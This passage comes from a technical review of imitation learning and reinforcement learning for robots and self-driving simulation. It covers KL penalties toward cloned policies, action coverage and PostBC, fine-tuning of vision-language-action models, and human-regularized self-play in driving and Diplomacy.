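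A heavier-tailed distribution gives more probability to commands far from its centre. For a Laplace distribution, the pull towards the centre grows with 1/σ_ref instead of 1/σ_ref², where σ_ref is now the distribution's scale. When σ_ref is 0.05 and the command is 0.5 from the centre, the pull before multiplying by λ is 20, compared with 200 for a Gaussian. Rudner and colleagues found that a Laplace reference policy did slightly better than learning without demonstrations for the four-legged robot, but the hand learned nothing useful on either task. The Laplace policy's scale also became smaller in states away from the demonstrations.

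*Ensembles* are a more promising idea. One clones several networks separately and combines them, so that the variance includes their disagreement:

$$\sigma^2_{\mathrm{ref}} = \text{average of the networks' } \sigma^2 + \text{variance of their means}$$

If two networks each have σ = 0.05 and their means are −0.5 and 0.5, their combined standard deviation is about 0.5. If both extrapolate to the same wrong command, the combined standard deviation stays at 0.05. Rudner and colleagues found that ensembles of up to ten networks were only slightly better than a single network, and the variance still collapsed in some regions.

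The results in reinforcement learning were mixed. On Half Cheetah with 15 demonstrations, a 15-network ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout both improved on the earlier methods but scored lower than N-PPAC. Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units. Both methods fell further behind N-PPAC with a single demonstration, and on the door task neither gave a variance good enough for learning. Ensembles may therefore be adequate when the demonstrations cover the task well, although they are least needed then.

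Weight decay did not correct the variance either, and when it was strong, the network also fitted the demonstrators' own variability badly. BRAC instead adds a bonus during cloning that rewards the policy for spreading its probability across actions. This reduced the collapse in the door task, but the variance was still higher near the demonstrations than elsewhere, apart from isolated regions of high variance. This is probably because BRAC calculates the bonus only in the recorded states, so the bonus does not directly train the policy in other states.

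Watson and colleagues make the policy network's final layer wide and give it a periodic activation function, such as a sine wave, so that the network approximates a Gaussian process with the same uncertainty in every state before training. Away from the data, the trained policy then tends to return to a broad distribution over actions, and running it takes about as much computation as running an ordinary network. The approximation works best if earlier layers first compress the state to fewer than about 20 numbers, because distances are less informative in higher dimensions.

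They also train the mean μ by squared error and fit the variance separately, because maximum likelihood can make a network treat hard-to-predict commands as noise and raise σ instead of improving μ. This problem occurs on the demonstrations themselves, and may be part of why cloned policies did worse in Li and colleagues' experiments when they also had to learn the variance of their actions.

Watson and colleagues use the resulting clone as a reference policy and also to define a reward that is high for the demonstrator's actions and close to zero in unfamiliar states. Penalising divergence from the clone kept training stable, while a reference policy that gave all actions equal probability led to erratic policies. With practice, their method matched or improved on cloning in simulated hand tasks. Because the network only approximates the desired behaviour, they also correct the reward during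 practice, which helped most when there were few demonstrations.

*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) avoids using the penalty. It combines the learner with a hand-built controller and lets whichever is less uncertain dominate the choice of action, so the controller takes over in states that are new to the learner. This is attractive if a cautious controller already exists, but replacing the controller with an overconfident clone would bring back the original problem.

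### Do diffusion and token-based policies have the same fault?

Many robot policies from 2025 and 2026 do not output a single bell curve, so Proposition 1 does not apply to them directly. A diffusion policy has no simple formula for the probability of its final command, but adding up the divergences of its individual steps still gives an upper limit on the divergence between the final commands.

In *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, the standard deviation of each step follows a fixed schedule and falls to about 0.0001 at the end. The schedule is the same in every state, so the variance of a step can neither collapse nor grow in unfamiliar states. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, a difference of 0.01 between the learner's last step and the reference policy's adds 5,000 to the divergence. With the floor of 0.1, the same difference adds 0.005. A penalty calculated this way therefore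 depends heavily on a setting unrelated to how familiar the state is.

The final command could still vary more in unfamiliar states, because the steps build on one another. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of this. The researchers trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of a robot grasping a cup, one for each cup position, then gave it unrelated images, including cats and dogs. The policy still output a close copy of a recorded movement, usually the same one or two. A penalty for deviating from such a policy would probably pull the learner towards an irrelevant movement. The researchers did not train a learner with a penalty or measure the policy's probabilities, and they expect that much larger datasets could lead to real generalization.

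Other policies divide each command into *tokens*, chosen from a fixed list as a chatbot chooses words. The network gives every token some probability, so the divergence is finite. As the reference policy's probability for a token shrinks, the gradient with respect to the learner's outputs grows only logarithmically, so it is much less likely to explode. But the divergence does not depend on how similar two commands are. A learner that moves the gripper one millimetre further than the reference policy would can receive as large a penalty as one that moves it the opposite way.

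Token-based policies can also be confidently wrong. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens with task success for four models in simulation. Around the middle of an episode, confidence was clearly lower in attempts that would fail, the opposite of a collapse in uncertainty, but the difference shrank again near the end. A model may still be confident about its next movement after an irreversible mistake, such as knocking over a bottle.

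Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced its mismatch with actual success by up to about 40% for one of the models. Zollo and Zemel did not separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones or use the models as reference policies, so their results do not show how much a penalty for leaving a token-based policy would mislead a learner.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a large model without using it as the reference policy. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) froze the pretrained robot model π0.5 and trained a small second policy by behavioural cloning, using the periodic final layer described above. The robot carries out the average of the two policies' commands. Reinforcement learning changes only the small policy and penalises it for deviating from its original cloned version,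 so the penalty never needs π0.5's probabilities.

With 200 demonstrations per task, this method reached a success rate of at least 90% on five of six simulated tasks, without the usual drop at the start of practice. On a threading task, success rose from 14% to 92%. A baseline that began with the same small clone, but had no penalty and learned from the ordinary task reward, did worse on most tasks. Since the reward and the penalty both differed, we can't tell from this comparison how much the penalty contributed. Scherer and colleagues warn that their method needs more practice when there are too few demonstrations to produce a good clone.

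## Can reinforcement learning find actions the demonstrations did not show?

A penalty can hold a learner back, but removing it does not guarantee that the learner will find better actions. If the learner practises by sampling from the cloned policy, it never tries an action with probability zero, so no reward can reinforce that action. As under the penalty, a very small probability is nearly as bad as zero.

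Wagenmaker and colleagues measure the problem with *action coverage*. A policy π covers the demonstrator's actions with parameter γ > 0 if, for every state s, step h and action a,

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \gamma\,\pi^{\mathrm{E}}_h(a \mid s)$$

If the person moves left over the block 5% of the time and the clone does so 0.5% of the time, γ is at most 0.1, and the clone needs about ten times as many visits to that state as the person to move left once. If the clone never moves left, coverage fails for every γ above zero, however well the clone matches the person everywhere else.

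The definition covers every action the demonstrator might take, including those not in the recordings. It does not require a policy to try actions the demonstrator would never take.

### A good clone that cannot improve

Proposition 2 in Wagenmaker and colleagues' paper shows that ordinary cloning can fail this test and that reinforcement learning may then be useless. The example is in effect a machine with three buttons. The demonstrator presses the first button 96% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. The first button earns nothing, and one of the other two earns 1, but the learner doesn't know which.

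With five demonstrations, there is an 82% chance that all of them show the first button. The clone then always presses that button and earns nothing, which is nearly perfect when judged by lost reward because the demonstrator earns only 0.02 on average. However, the learner could practise by pressing the first button a million times and still learn nothing about the other two. It can only guess between them, and in the worse of the two cases it loses at least 0.5 on average. If the clone instead pressed each of the other buttons once in 100 times, it would find the winning one after about 100 presses and could earn 1 every time from then on.

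For any ε up to 1/8, there is a task of this kind on which a clone trained on fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations has at least an even chance of excluding every policy within ε of the demonstrator. The result applies to learners that gather experience only by running the clone; a learner that also tried random buttons would avoid this problem.

### The price of random actions

The obvious fix is to make the clone act at random with some small probability α. Proposition 3 gives an example task in which this can lose reward. In half of the episodes, the demonstrator has to repeat one action until the end, and any other action forfeits the reward. The other episodes start in one of many states where the demonstrator chooses at random between two actions, one slightly better than the other. One of these states occurs about once in N episodes, where N is the number of demonstrations. There is at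 least a 9% chance that the demonstrations show this state exactly once, with the worse action, in which case the clone never takes the better one unless it acts at random.

Random actions would correct this, but they also ruin long episodes. Suppose a task has 100 steps and four actions, and any wrong action ends the episode. To keep the chance that a random action ends the episode below 5%, α, the probability of choosing uniformly at random at each step, can be at most about 0.0007. The clone then takes any particular missing action about once in 5,800 visits to a state.

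If the noisy policy has to meet the same guarantee as ordinary cloning, a loss of order H²S log N / N, then γ can be at most of order

$$\frac{1}{A}\cdot\frac{H^2 S\log N}{N}$$

where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. This limit falls as N grows. More demonstrations make the clone better, which leaves less room for noise, so any action that is still missing becomes harder to find.

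### Adding uncertainty only where data are thin

Wagenmaker and colleagues propose that the noise depend on how much the demonstrations show about each state. They first treat all possible demonstrators as equally likely, then calculate how probable each one is given the demonstrations, and average their action probabilities, weighted by these probabilities. Ordinary cloning uses only the most likely demonstrator. When there are few enough states to list, the average is the add-one policy from the earlier examples.

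They do not use the average on its own. Their policy follows ordinary cloning most of the time and the average with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\max\{A,\,H,\,\log(HN)\}}$$

By Theorem 1, this mixture keeps ordinary cloning's guarantee on lost reward, up to a constant factor. Ignoring logarithms, it also covers the demonstrator's rarer actions with γ of about 1/(A + H). For actions the demonstrator takes often, the guarantee can be weaker by another factor of A.

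Suppose a 100-step episode passes through 99 states that the demonstrations show 100 times each and one state that they show only three times, and the demonstrator always took the same action in each state. With α = 1/100, and leaving out some extra smoothing that the proof uses, the mixture has a 3.2% chance of taking at least one action during the episode that the demonstrator did not take. In the rarely shown state, it tries each such action once in 700 visits. Uniform noise with the same 3.2% chance tries each one only about once in 9,100 visits, because it takes most of its random actions in states where the demonstrator's choice is already clear.

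Theorem 2 shows that no method can do much better in general. In one example, a task has a single decision, and the demonstrator nearly always takes the first action but takes one other action with probability 1/(2N). That other action is probably missing from the N demonstrations, so a policy that has to cover it must give some probability to all A − 1 candidates. Only the first action earns a reward, so giving probability to the others lowers the expected reward. A policy that matches the guarantee of ordinary cloning can therefore reach a γ of at most order (log N)/A.

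This guarantee nearly matches the limit in Theorem 1 when an episode has no more steps than there are actions. With 100 steps and four actions, the guarantee is about 1/104, well below the limit of about 1/4, so a better method might exist.

Coverage also doesn't guarantee fast learning. If a task gives a reward only at the end and requires, in the same episode, two actions missing from the demonstrations, each with a probability of 1/700, the learner finds the combination about once in 490,000 episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues call coverage a necessary condition in some cases and leave open what would be sufficient.

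### From counts to camera images

With continuous commands and camera images, there is nothing to count. A simpler case shows how much noise to add. Suppose the demonstrator's commands in one state form a bell curve with known variance σ², and the learner's initial guess about its centre has a variance of 1. After n recorded commands, the remaining uncertainty about the centre has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n}$$

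If σ is 0.1, the standard deviation of the added noise is 1 with no recordings, 0.06 with three and 0.01 with 100.

The practical algorithm, PostBC, estimates this uncertainty from the disagreement between networks:

1. Build several resampled versions of the dataset, for example by drawing whole runs at random with replacement. Some runs then appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Train one network on each version to predict the action by squared error.
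3. For each recorded state, measure how much the networks' predictions vary.
4. Train a generative policy, such as a diffusion policy, on the original data, but add fresh random noise of this size to the recorded action each time it comes up in training.

With five demonstrations, each resampled version leaves out a given run with probability (4/5)^5, or about 33%. If only one of the five runs approaches the block from the left, about a third of the networks are trained without any example of that approach and have to extrapolate. Their predictions for it should differ from those of the other networks, so the final policy learns a wider range of commands for that approach than for one that all five runs share.

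The final stage is still supervised learning, so PostBC needs no rewards before practice begins. But it adds noise only in recorded states. In states that no demonstration reached, the spread of the policy's actions still depends on how the network extrapolates, so PostBC does not directly fix the collapse of variance there.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested PostBC on Robomimic, a set of simulated arm tasks with human demonstrations, and on Libero, where a simulated robot follows written instructions such as putting a bowl in a drawer. They improved the clones with *best-of-N sampling*, among other methods. The robot attempts the task 1,000 times, and a critic is trained on the successes and failures. The robot then samples N actions in each state and carries out the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives success rates after this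 procedure. "Uniform noise" is a clone trained with the same amount of noise in every state, and its results are for the best of several noise levels.

| Task | Demonstrations | Ordinary clone | Uniform noise | PostBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 20 | 59.4% | 61.5% | 74.2% |
| Move a can | 300 | 70.3% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 300 | 44.8% | 48.1% | 52.4% |
| 16 Libero tasks | 25 per task | 33.1% | 43.1% | 55.1% |

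PostBC beat ordinary cloning throughout. Its advantage over uniform noise was clear on Libero but smaller on two of the Robomimic tasks, and uniform noise did slightly better at moving the can. The poor theoretical results for uniform noise come from tasks where a single random action makes the whole attempt fail, whereas a small error in a continuous command is often harmless.

Before practice, PostBC performed about as well as ordinary cloning, as Theorem 1 would suggest. It scored 69.7% against 71.0% at lifting the cube, and 23.5% against 22.2% on Libero. On the cube task, ordinary cloning fell from 71.0% without practice to 59.4% after best-of-N sampling, so much of the gap of 15 percentage points in the table seems to come from the critic picking bad actions for the ordinary clone.

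Most of the best-of-N clones had far more than a handful of demonstrations. Other experiments, which gave the clones five demonstrations for the cube, ten for the can and 30 for the nut, used DSRL. This method freezes a diffusion policy and trains a small second policy to choose the random noise from which the frozen policy generates each command. When DSRL started from PostBC instead of ordinary cloning, it needed about half as much practice to reach 75% success with the cube and the can, and it did much better with the nut. With 50 demonstrations of the nut task, ordinary cloning was an equally good starting point, which fits the theory because more data leave less uncertainty. But PostBC kept an advantage on the same task in the best-of-N experiment with 300 demonstrations, so a shortage of data cannot be the only reason it helps.

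The researchers gave a real robot, a WidowX arm, ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, then let it make 100 practice attempts. With PostBC, successes rose from 7 to 13 in 20 trials, and with ordinary cloning from 3 to 5. The researchers also replaced the corn with a banana, which no demonstration showed, and let the robot practise picking it up. Successes rose from 4 to 16 with PostBC and from 2 to 10 with ordinary cloning. With only 20 trials each, chance could account for differences of a few successes.

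Another test on the cube task, using 2,000 practice attempts, separated two possible benefits of a wider policy. One policy gathered the experience for training the critic, and the other supplied the actions from which the critic chose.

| Policy that practised | Policy that supplied the final choices | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | Ordinary clone | 68.1% |
| Ordinary clone | PostBC | 82.7% |
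| PostBC | Ordinary clone | 29.4% |
| PostBC | PostBC | 81.3% |

PostBC helped by giving the critic more actions to choose from after practice, even when the critic had learned only from the ordinary clone's attempts. Practising with PostBC gave no advantage. On this task, at least, PostBC did not help by overcoming the failure in the three-button example, where practice fails to discover rewards.

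### Robot models tuned on one demonstration

Large robot models have improved greatly from a single demonstration per task, although the results discussed so far suggest that a policy cloned from very few demonstrations should be a poor starting point.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, trained a vision-language-action model on LIBERO-Long, ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. With one demonstration per task, the cloned model succeeded in 17.1% of trials. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure raised this to 91.7%, above the 86.5% that the same model reached by cloning all 50 demonstrations per task. The model must have had some success on all ten tasks, because failing one completely would have capped the average at 90%.

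The researchers used no KL penalty, since they expected it to limit exploration. They also made the policy's actions more varied during practice by raising the *sampling temperature* from 1 to 1.6. This raises each action's probability to the power 1/1.6 and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one action has nearly all the probability and another has one in a million, the rare action's probability rises to about one in 5,600. A higher temperature cannot make an action with probability zero possible, but this model's commands consist of tokens, which all have some probability. The higher temperature improved the success rate on LIBERO-Long by about 15 percentage points.

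Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, report an even larger jump, from 3.5% to 97.2% with one demonstration. This is the best of five cases in which a small model first learned a task from 50 demonstrations in one scene and then received a single demonstration of it in a new scene. When the new task had a different goal, such as putting a mug on the left plate instead of the right one, three demonstrations gave an average success rate of 0.7%, which reinforcement learning raised to 59.7%. For the same kind of model without such earlier training, trained on LIBERO-Long with one demonstration per task, reinforcement learning added 20.8 percentage points.

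The phrase "one demonstration" can be misleading, because the model that Li, Zuo and colleagues used is built on OpenVLA, which had already learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations, according to Tan and colleagues. The single demonstration mainly had to connect existing skills to a new task. The earlier training supplied the range of actions that PostBC tries to create by adding noise.

### When a weak clone is enough

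A clone can be weak because it seldom does the right thing or because it never does. Reinforcement learning can correct rare success fairly easily. The method of Tan and colleagues makes this precise. For each starting position, the small model attempts the task 16 times, and the advantage of attempt k is its reward minus the average reward of the other 15:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j\ne k} R_j$$

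If only one of the 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is 1 and that of each failed attempt is −1/15. Training then makes every action in the successful attempt more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model cannot learn from the group, so the algorithm discards the group and tries another starting position.

With a success rate of 3.5%, 43% of groups contain at least one success. That share falls to 11% when the success rate is 0.7%, and to about one group in 600 when it is one in 10,000. If the success rate is zero, no group contains a success. The starting success rate therefore mostly determines how long the learner takes to produce its first useful attempts. After that, each improvement produces more successes to learn from.

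Finding actions the demonstrations did not show depends on it being practical to make many attempts. The largest improvements took fifteen rounds of 160 attempts, or 2,400 in total, not counting the discarded groups. A simulator can run these quickly, but on a real arm they would take 40 hours at one minute each. With only 100 attempts, as on the WidowX arm, a clone with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of never succeeding.

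Practice also has to begin in enough different situations. Tan and colleagues started training from the same clone of one demonstration each time and varied only the number of starting positions for practice. More positions led to considerably higher success. The extra positions don't require further demonstrations. In the block task, someone would only have to put the block on the nine spots that the recording missed.

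Even with the same starting model, results vary between methods. *Agentic-VLA* (2026) also starts from one demonstration per task, and raises the cloned model's score on LIBERO-Long from 15.1% to 51.2%. An earlier reinforcement learning method in the same comparison reached 37.1%. Success in these simulations may not carry over to harder tasks. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that SimpleVLA-RL performed poorly at folding a shirt and its training sometimes became unstable, though this comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

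### New behaviour from familiar actions

Li, Zuo and colleagues also saw their model develop a behaviour absent from its demonstrations, which they call "pushcut". In a simulated task of moving a can next to a pot, the cloned model grasped the can and carried it, but after reinforcement learning the model pushed it across the table. The reward depended only on where the can ended up, so it did not favour grasping over pushing.

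This is consistent with the argument about probability zero. Action coverage concerns single actions in single states, and a push is a sequence of small arm movements. A policy can give each movement a reasonable probability even if no demonstration contains the whole sequence. The can task is not an example of learning from a handful of demonstrations, however, because the supervised stage on that benchmark used 1,000 per task.

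### Widening and narrowing the range of actions

Fine-tuning methods from 2026 differ over whether reinforcement learning should look beyond the clone or choose among what the clone already does. Sun and Song (2026) argue for choosing in *From Prior to Pro*, and their method, DICE-RL, uses reinforcement learning to narrow the clone's range of actions around those that succeed. It therefore needs a clone that already produces workable actions at least some of the time. They trained clones on 20 demonstrations for one simulated task and 50 for the others, and stopped training early to preserve variety. The clone that performs best on its own may not be the best one to improve with reinforcement learning, so stopping early does not necessarily contradict Park and Levine's finding that longer training produced better clones.

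DICE-RL freezes the clone and trains a small network to correct it. If z is the random noise from which the clone generates a command, the robot carries out

$$a = \pi^{\mathrm{BC}}(s,z) + c(s,z)$$

where c is the correction. Training minimises −Q(s,a) + β‖c(s,z)‖², so a correction has to raise the estimated value enough to justify its size. This works like a penalty for leaving the clone, but it measures the difference between commands directly and does not need the clone's probabilities. An overconfident clone therefore cannot make it explode.

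The penalty would also discourage corrections that are better than the clone's command. DICE-RL removes it when the critic's estimate for the corrected command is at least as high as for the clone's command and slightly below the return the robot has actually achieved from that state. Suppose the critic estimates 0.6 for the clone's command and 0.9 for the corrected one. If the recorded return is 0.95, the penalty is removed. If it is 0.5, the penalty stays, because the critic's estimate is probably too high. During practice, the robot also generates several corrected commands and carries out the one with the highest estimated value. Sun and Song report stable and efficient learning on long simulated tasks and on a real belt-assembly task.

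Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) stay even closer to the clone in *Efficient Diffusion Policy Fine Tuning with Latent Noise Representation Bridging*. Like DSRL, the main version of their method only learns which starting noise to feed into a frozen policy. This makes it harder to train a critic, because different noise values can produce the same command, while similar ones can produce different commands. They therefore train one shared representation for noise values and commands, so that the critic gives a noise value the same score as the command it produces. They report up to two or three times the performance of earlier methods on some tasks. The method can make rare commands common, but it cannot add commands that the frozen policy is unable to generate.

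Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, try to widen the range instead. They object that PostBC's noise can make a robot dither, because random changes to successive commands are typically unrelated. Their method adds noise to the policy's *inputs* during cloning. With a little noise, the policy cannot distinguish similar situations and uses actions from all of them. With maximum noise, the input contains no information, and the policy samples from all the actions in its training data. The actions still come in coherent sequences that a demonstrator carried out in some situation.

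Reinforcement learning then controls the amount of input noise at every step. In a simple maze whose goal position was missing from the training data, the ordinary clone led the agent away from the goal when the agent was far from it. A policy that ignored the goal was more likely to choose useful directions there, but it was too erratic close to the goal, where the ordinary clone worked better. The best amount of noise can therefore change within an episode. On real robots, TMRL learned manipulation tasks in under an hour of practice, while the method it was compared with hardly ever succeeded.

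Input noise can only produce actions that occur somewhere in the training data. If the five recordings of the block task never show the gripper rotating, input noise will not make the arm rotate it, but noise added to the commands might. However, command noise also produces more movements that nobody has shown to be safe. Input noise may be enough for a clone trained on many tasks, because the missing action probably appears in one of the other tasks, but a handful of demonstrations of a single task contains far fewer actions to draw on.

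## How much human driving data does a reference policy need?

In most of the experiments so far, the demonstrations helped a robot succeed at a task. Cornelisse and colleagues study simulated cars that can reach their destinations without demonstrations, but may drive in ways that people do not expect. The cars learn by *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control all the road users in a scene. Adding a penalty for deviating from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving reduced the collisions the cars caused in recorded human traffic by about two-thirds.

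### Why self-play can settle on the wrong convention

Self-play without human data works well in chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a policy that has fully converged against copies of itself will not lose on average to any opponent. Driving is different because drivers also have to coordinate. Everyone can keep left or everyone can keep right, and in either case no driver gains by switching alone. The reward does not favour either convention, so self-play arrives at one of them by chance.

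In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten agents to drive on a small grid. An agent earned 1 point for each destination it reached and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in a group with the other convention. They then added a cloning term to an agent's training, using a few observations of the group it would join. Twenty state-action pairs were enough to lead it to the right convention, although a policy cloned from those pairs alone drove badly.

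A simplified calculation shows why so little data can be enough. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each gets a reward of 1 if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and −1 otherwise. The cloned policy keeps right 80% of the time, and the penalty for departing from it has weight λ = 0.075. The other cars are copies of the learner, and all of them start by choosing sides at random. The reward then favours neither side, so the penalty alone moves the learner to keeping right 80% of the time. Once the other cars do the same, keeping right earns 1.2 more on average than keeping left, and the best penalised policy keeps right 98.8% of the time. After a few more rounds, it settles at about 99.3%.

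The clone in this example is a poor driver, but it only has to nudge the cars toward one side of the road before they settle on the other. If all the cars already kept left, a penalty this weak would not make them switch, and they would still keep left about 97% of the time.

### Half an hour of driving

Cornelisse and colleagues took their scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings made by Waymo's cars. Each recording supplies a map and the starting position of every road user, and each road user's last recorded position becomes its destination. In simulation, a road user gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, -1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't cover staying in lane, speed or keeping a distance from others.

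The researchers cloned policies from about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. They used only the movements of the recording car, which had an expert human driver, because the sensors track other vehicles less accurately. They trained the learner, which does not start from the clone, with PPO, a policy gradient method that clips each update. The quantity that training minimises is

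$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\mathrm{BC}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

with λ = 0.075. The average runs over the states that the learner itself visits, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's cloning term applied only to recorded states. The clone comes first in the divergence, which leaves the learner fairly free to try new actions.

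Training took 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving at ten steps per second. It ran in only 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

In the main test, the policy controls the car that recorded the scene in 10,000 new scenes, while other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Some collisions are unavoidable as a result, such as when a replayed vehicle hits the car from behind. The researchers count a collision as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the car was moving towards that vehicle. The score is the share of trips in which the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road. For comparison, they tested SMART, a model that learns to imitate recorded traffic.

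| Policy | Human driving | Score | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | none | 0.967 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 0.941 | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.968 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.973 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.976 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
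| SMART | 30 minutes | 0.379 | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 0.654 | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, the at-fault collision rate falls from 2.1% to 0.7%. SMART has a higher rate despite learning from 52 days of driving, 2,500 times as much. Increasing the human data from 30 minutes to 30 hours makes no clear difference to the at-fault collision rate, given margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

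The score, however, rises only from 0.967 without human data to 0.968 with 30 minutes. One reason is that the car leaves the road more often, in 1.4% of trips instead of 0.6%. Collisions that were not the car's fault also rise, from 0.6% to 1.3% (the difference between the two collision columns). The penalised car drives more slowly, so replayed vehicles behind it, which cannot brake for it, may be running into it more often. If so, real drivers would avoid some of these collisions.

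Ten minutes of data worsens most of these measures. At-fault collisions fall, but total collisions rise and the score drops to 0.941. The table reports the best policies the researchers trained, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point may not replicate.

### Crash severity, driving style and harder traffic

Cornelisse and colleagues also found that the remaining at-fault collisions were milder. Without human data, 23.3% of collisions changed the car's velocity by more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injuries become much more likely. With the penalty, 2.0% did, or about one collision. The largest change in velocity fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second.

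This measure barely reflects harm to pedestrians. By the researchers' formula, a 1,500-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second changes speed by only about 0.5 metres per second.

The penalised cars kept larger gaps and gave way more often at junctions. They finished their trips in 64 steps on average, compared with 38 for cars trained without the penalty. The reward has no term for speed, but the researchers discount it by 1% per step. At the start of the trip, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 steps only 0.53, so training favours faster driving. The penalty partly corrects this, reducing the average distance by which cars ran ahead of or behind the recorded driver from 13.3 to 5.6 metres.

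Thirty minutes of human data raised the score on a standard realism test, which compares simulated movements with recorded ones, from 0.680 to 0.725. More data did not raise it further, and SMART reached 0.755 despite its collisions. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) found in *SPACER* that this test can penalise sensible driving. In one scene, a simulated car lost marks for continuing straight along the road because the recorded car had turned into a car park.

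Many of the Waymo scenes require little coordination, so Cornelisse and colleagues also selected the 200 held-out scenes in which the recording car's path crossed other paths most often. They ran these scenes with replayed traffic and with simple rule-based drivers that follow their lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

| Human driving | Score, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, rule-based traffic |
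|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.908 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 0.931 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.935 | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.949 | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 52 days (SMART) | 0.433 | 2.7% | not tested |

Here the human data improve the score in replayed traffic. But the policies with 30 minutes and 3 hours of data lose the advantage over SMART in at-fault collisions, although SMART completes far fewer trips. The benefit is also less certain when the other drivers react. With standard errors of about 0.4 percentage points, the 3.6% for three hours of data cannot be distinguished from the 3.8% for none. These reactive drivers follow rules and are not people, and the researchers leave open how far any of the results would apply to real roads.

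### How the learner surpasses the clone

In replayed traffic, the policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving completes only 37% of trips cleanly, and the one cloned from 30 hours completes only 67%. The reinforcement learning policy trained with a penalty for deviating from the 30-minute clone completes 97%.

This is possible because the penalty is weak compared with the reward for avoiding a crash. Suppose the car is drifting towards the kerb, and the clone steers back with probability 10% and carries on with probability 90%. Steering back leads to a reward of 1 and carrying on to a loss of 1. In a one-step version of the problem with λ = 0.075, the best penalised policy steers back 96.6% of the time. If both actions led to the same reward, it would copy the clone's probabilities exactly. The clone therefore has most influence over choices that the reward leaves open, such as which side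 to pass on or how long to wait at a junction. (PPO's loss is not measured in units of reward, so the actual trade-off will differ from these numbers.)

Practice also takes the learner to states that are rare in the recordings. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), two versions of the same driving model start close to the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back to its lane, but the cloned version turns too little and leaves the road.

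The learner does not fully correct the clone's mistakes. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) reports that off-road events increased as the penalty was strengthened. Cornelisse and Vinitsky concluded that the learner was still copying some of the clone's bad actions. The rise from 0.6% to 1.4% in the newer experiment may have the same cause. Cornelisse and colleagues say they do not know exactly how the learner corrects the clone, or how much the result depends on the clone's quality and on how widely it spreads its probabilities.

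### A test with live players

The driving experiments use recordings instead of live people. Researchers have tested the same idea with live players in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe but need allies to win. In the version without messages, players can signal their intentions only through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbour's army.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added a KL penalty to a program that plans by looking ahead. With a suitable weight, the program predicted human moves as accurately as the cloned policy and played much better. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the penalty to self-play. Its agents, named Diplodocus, drew a random penalty weight for each simulated player,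 so they practised against a mixture of human-like and more ruthless opponents. In real games, Diplodocus used a low weight for its own moves but assumed the other players would play more like people.

In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus finished first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. They scored 27% and 26% on average (an equal share would be 14%). DORA, an earlier program trained by self-play without human data, scored 13% and came 32nd. The researchers caution that the margins of error, about four percentage points for each program, are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus beats the best human players.

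An agent that started from the cloned policy but was trained without a penalty drifted away from human play, so a human starting point was not enough to preserve human conventions.

Compared with the driving tests, these results are better evidence that a penalty can help an agent cooperate with people. But they provide no evidence about small datasets, because the cloned policy learned from about 46,000 games.

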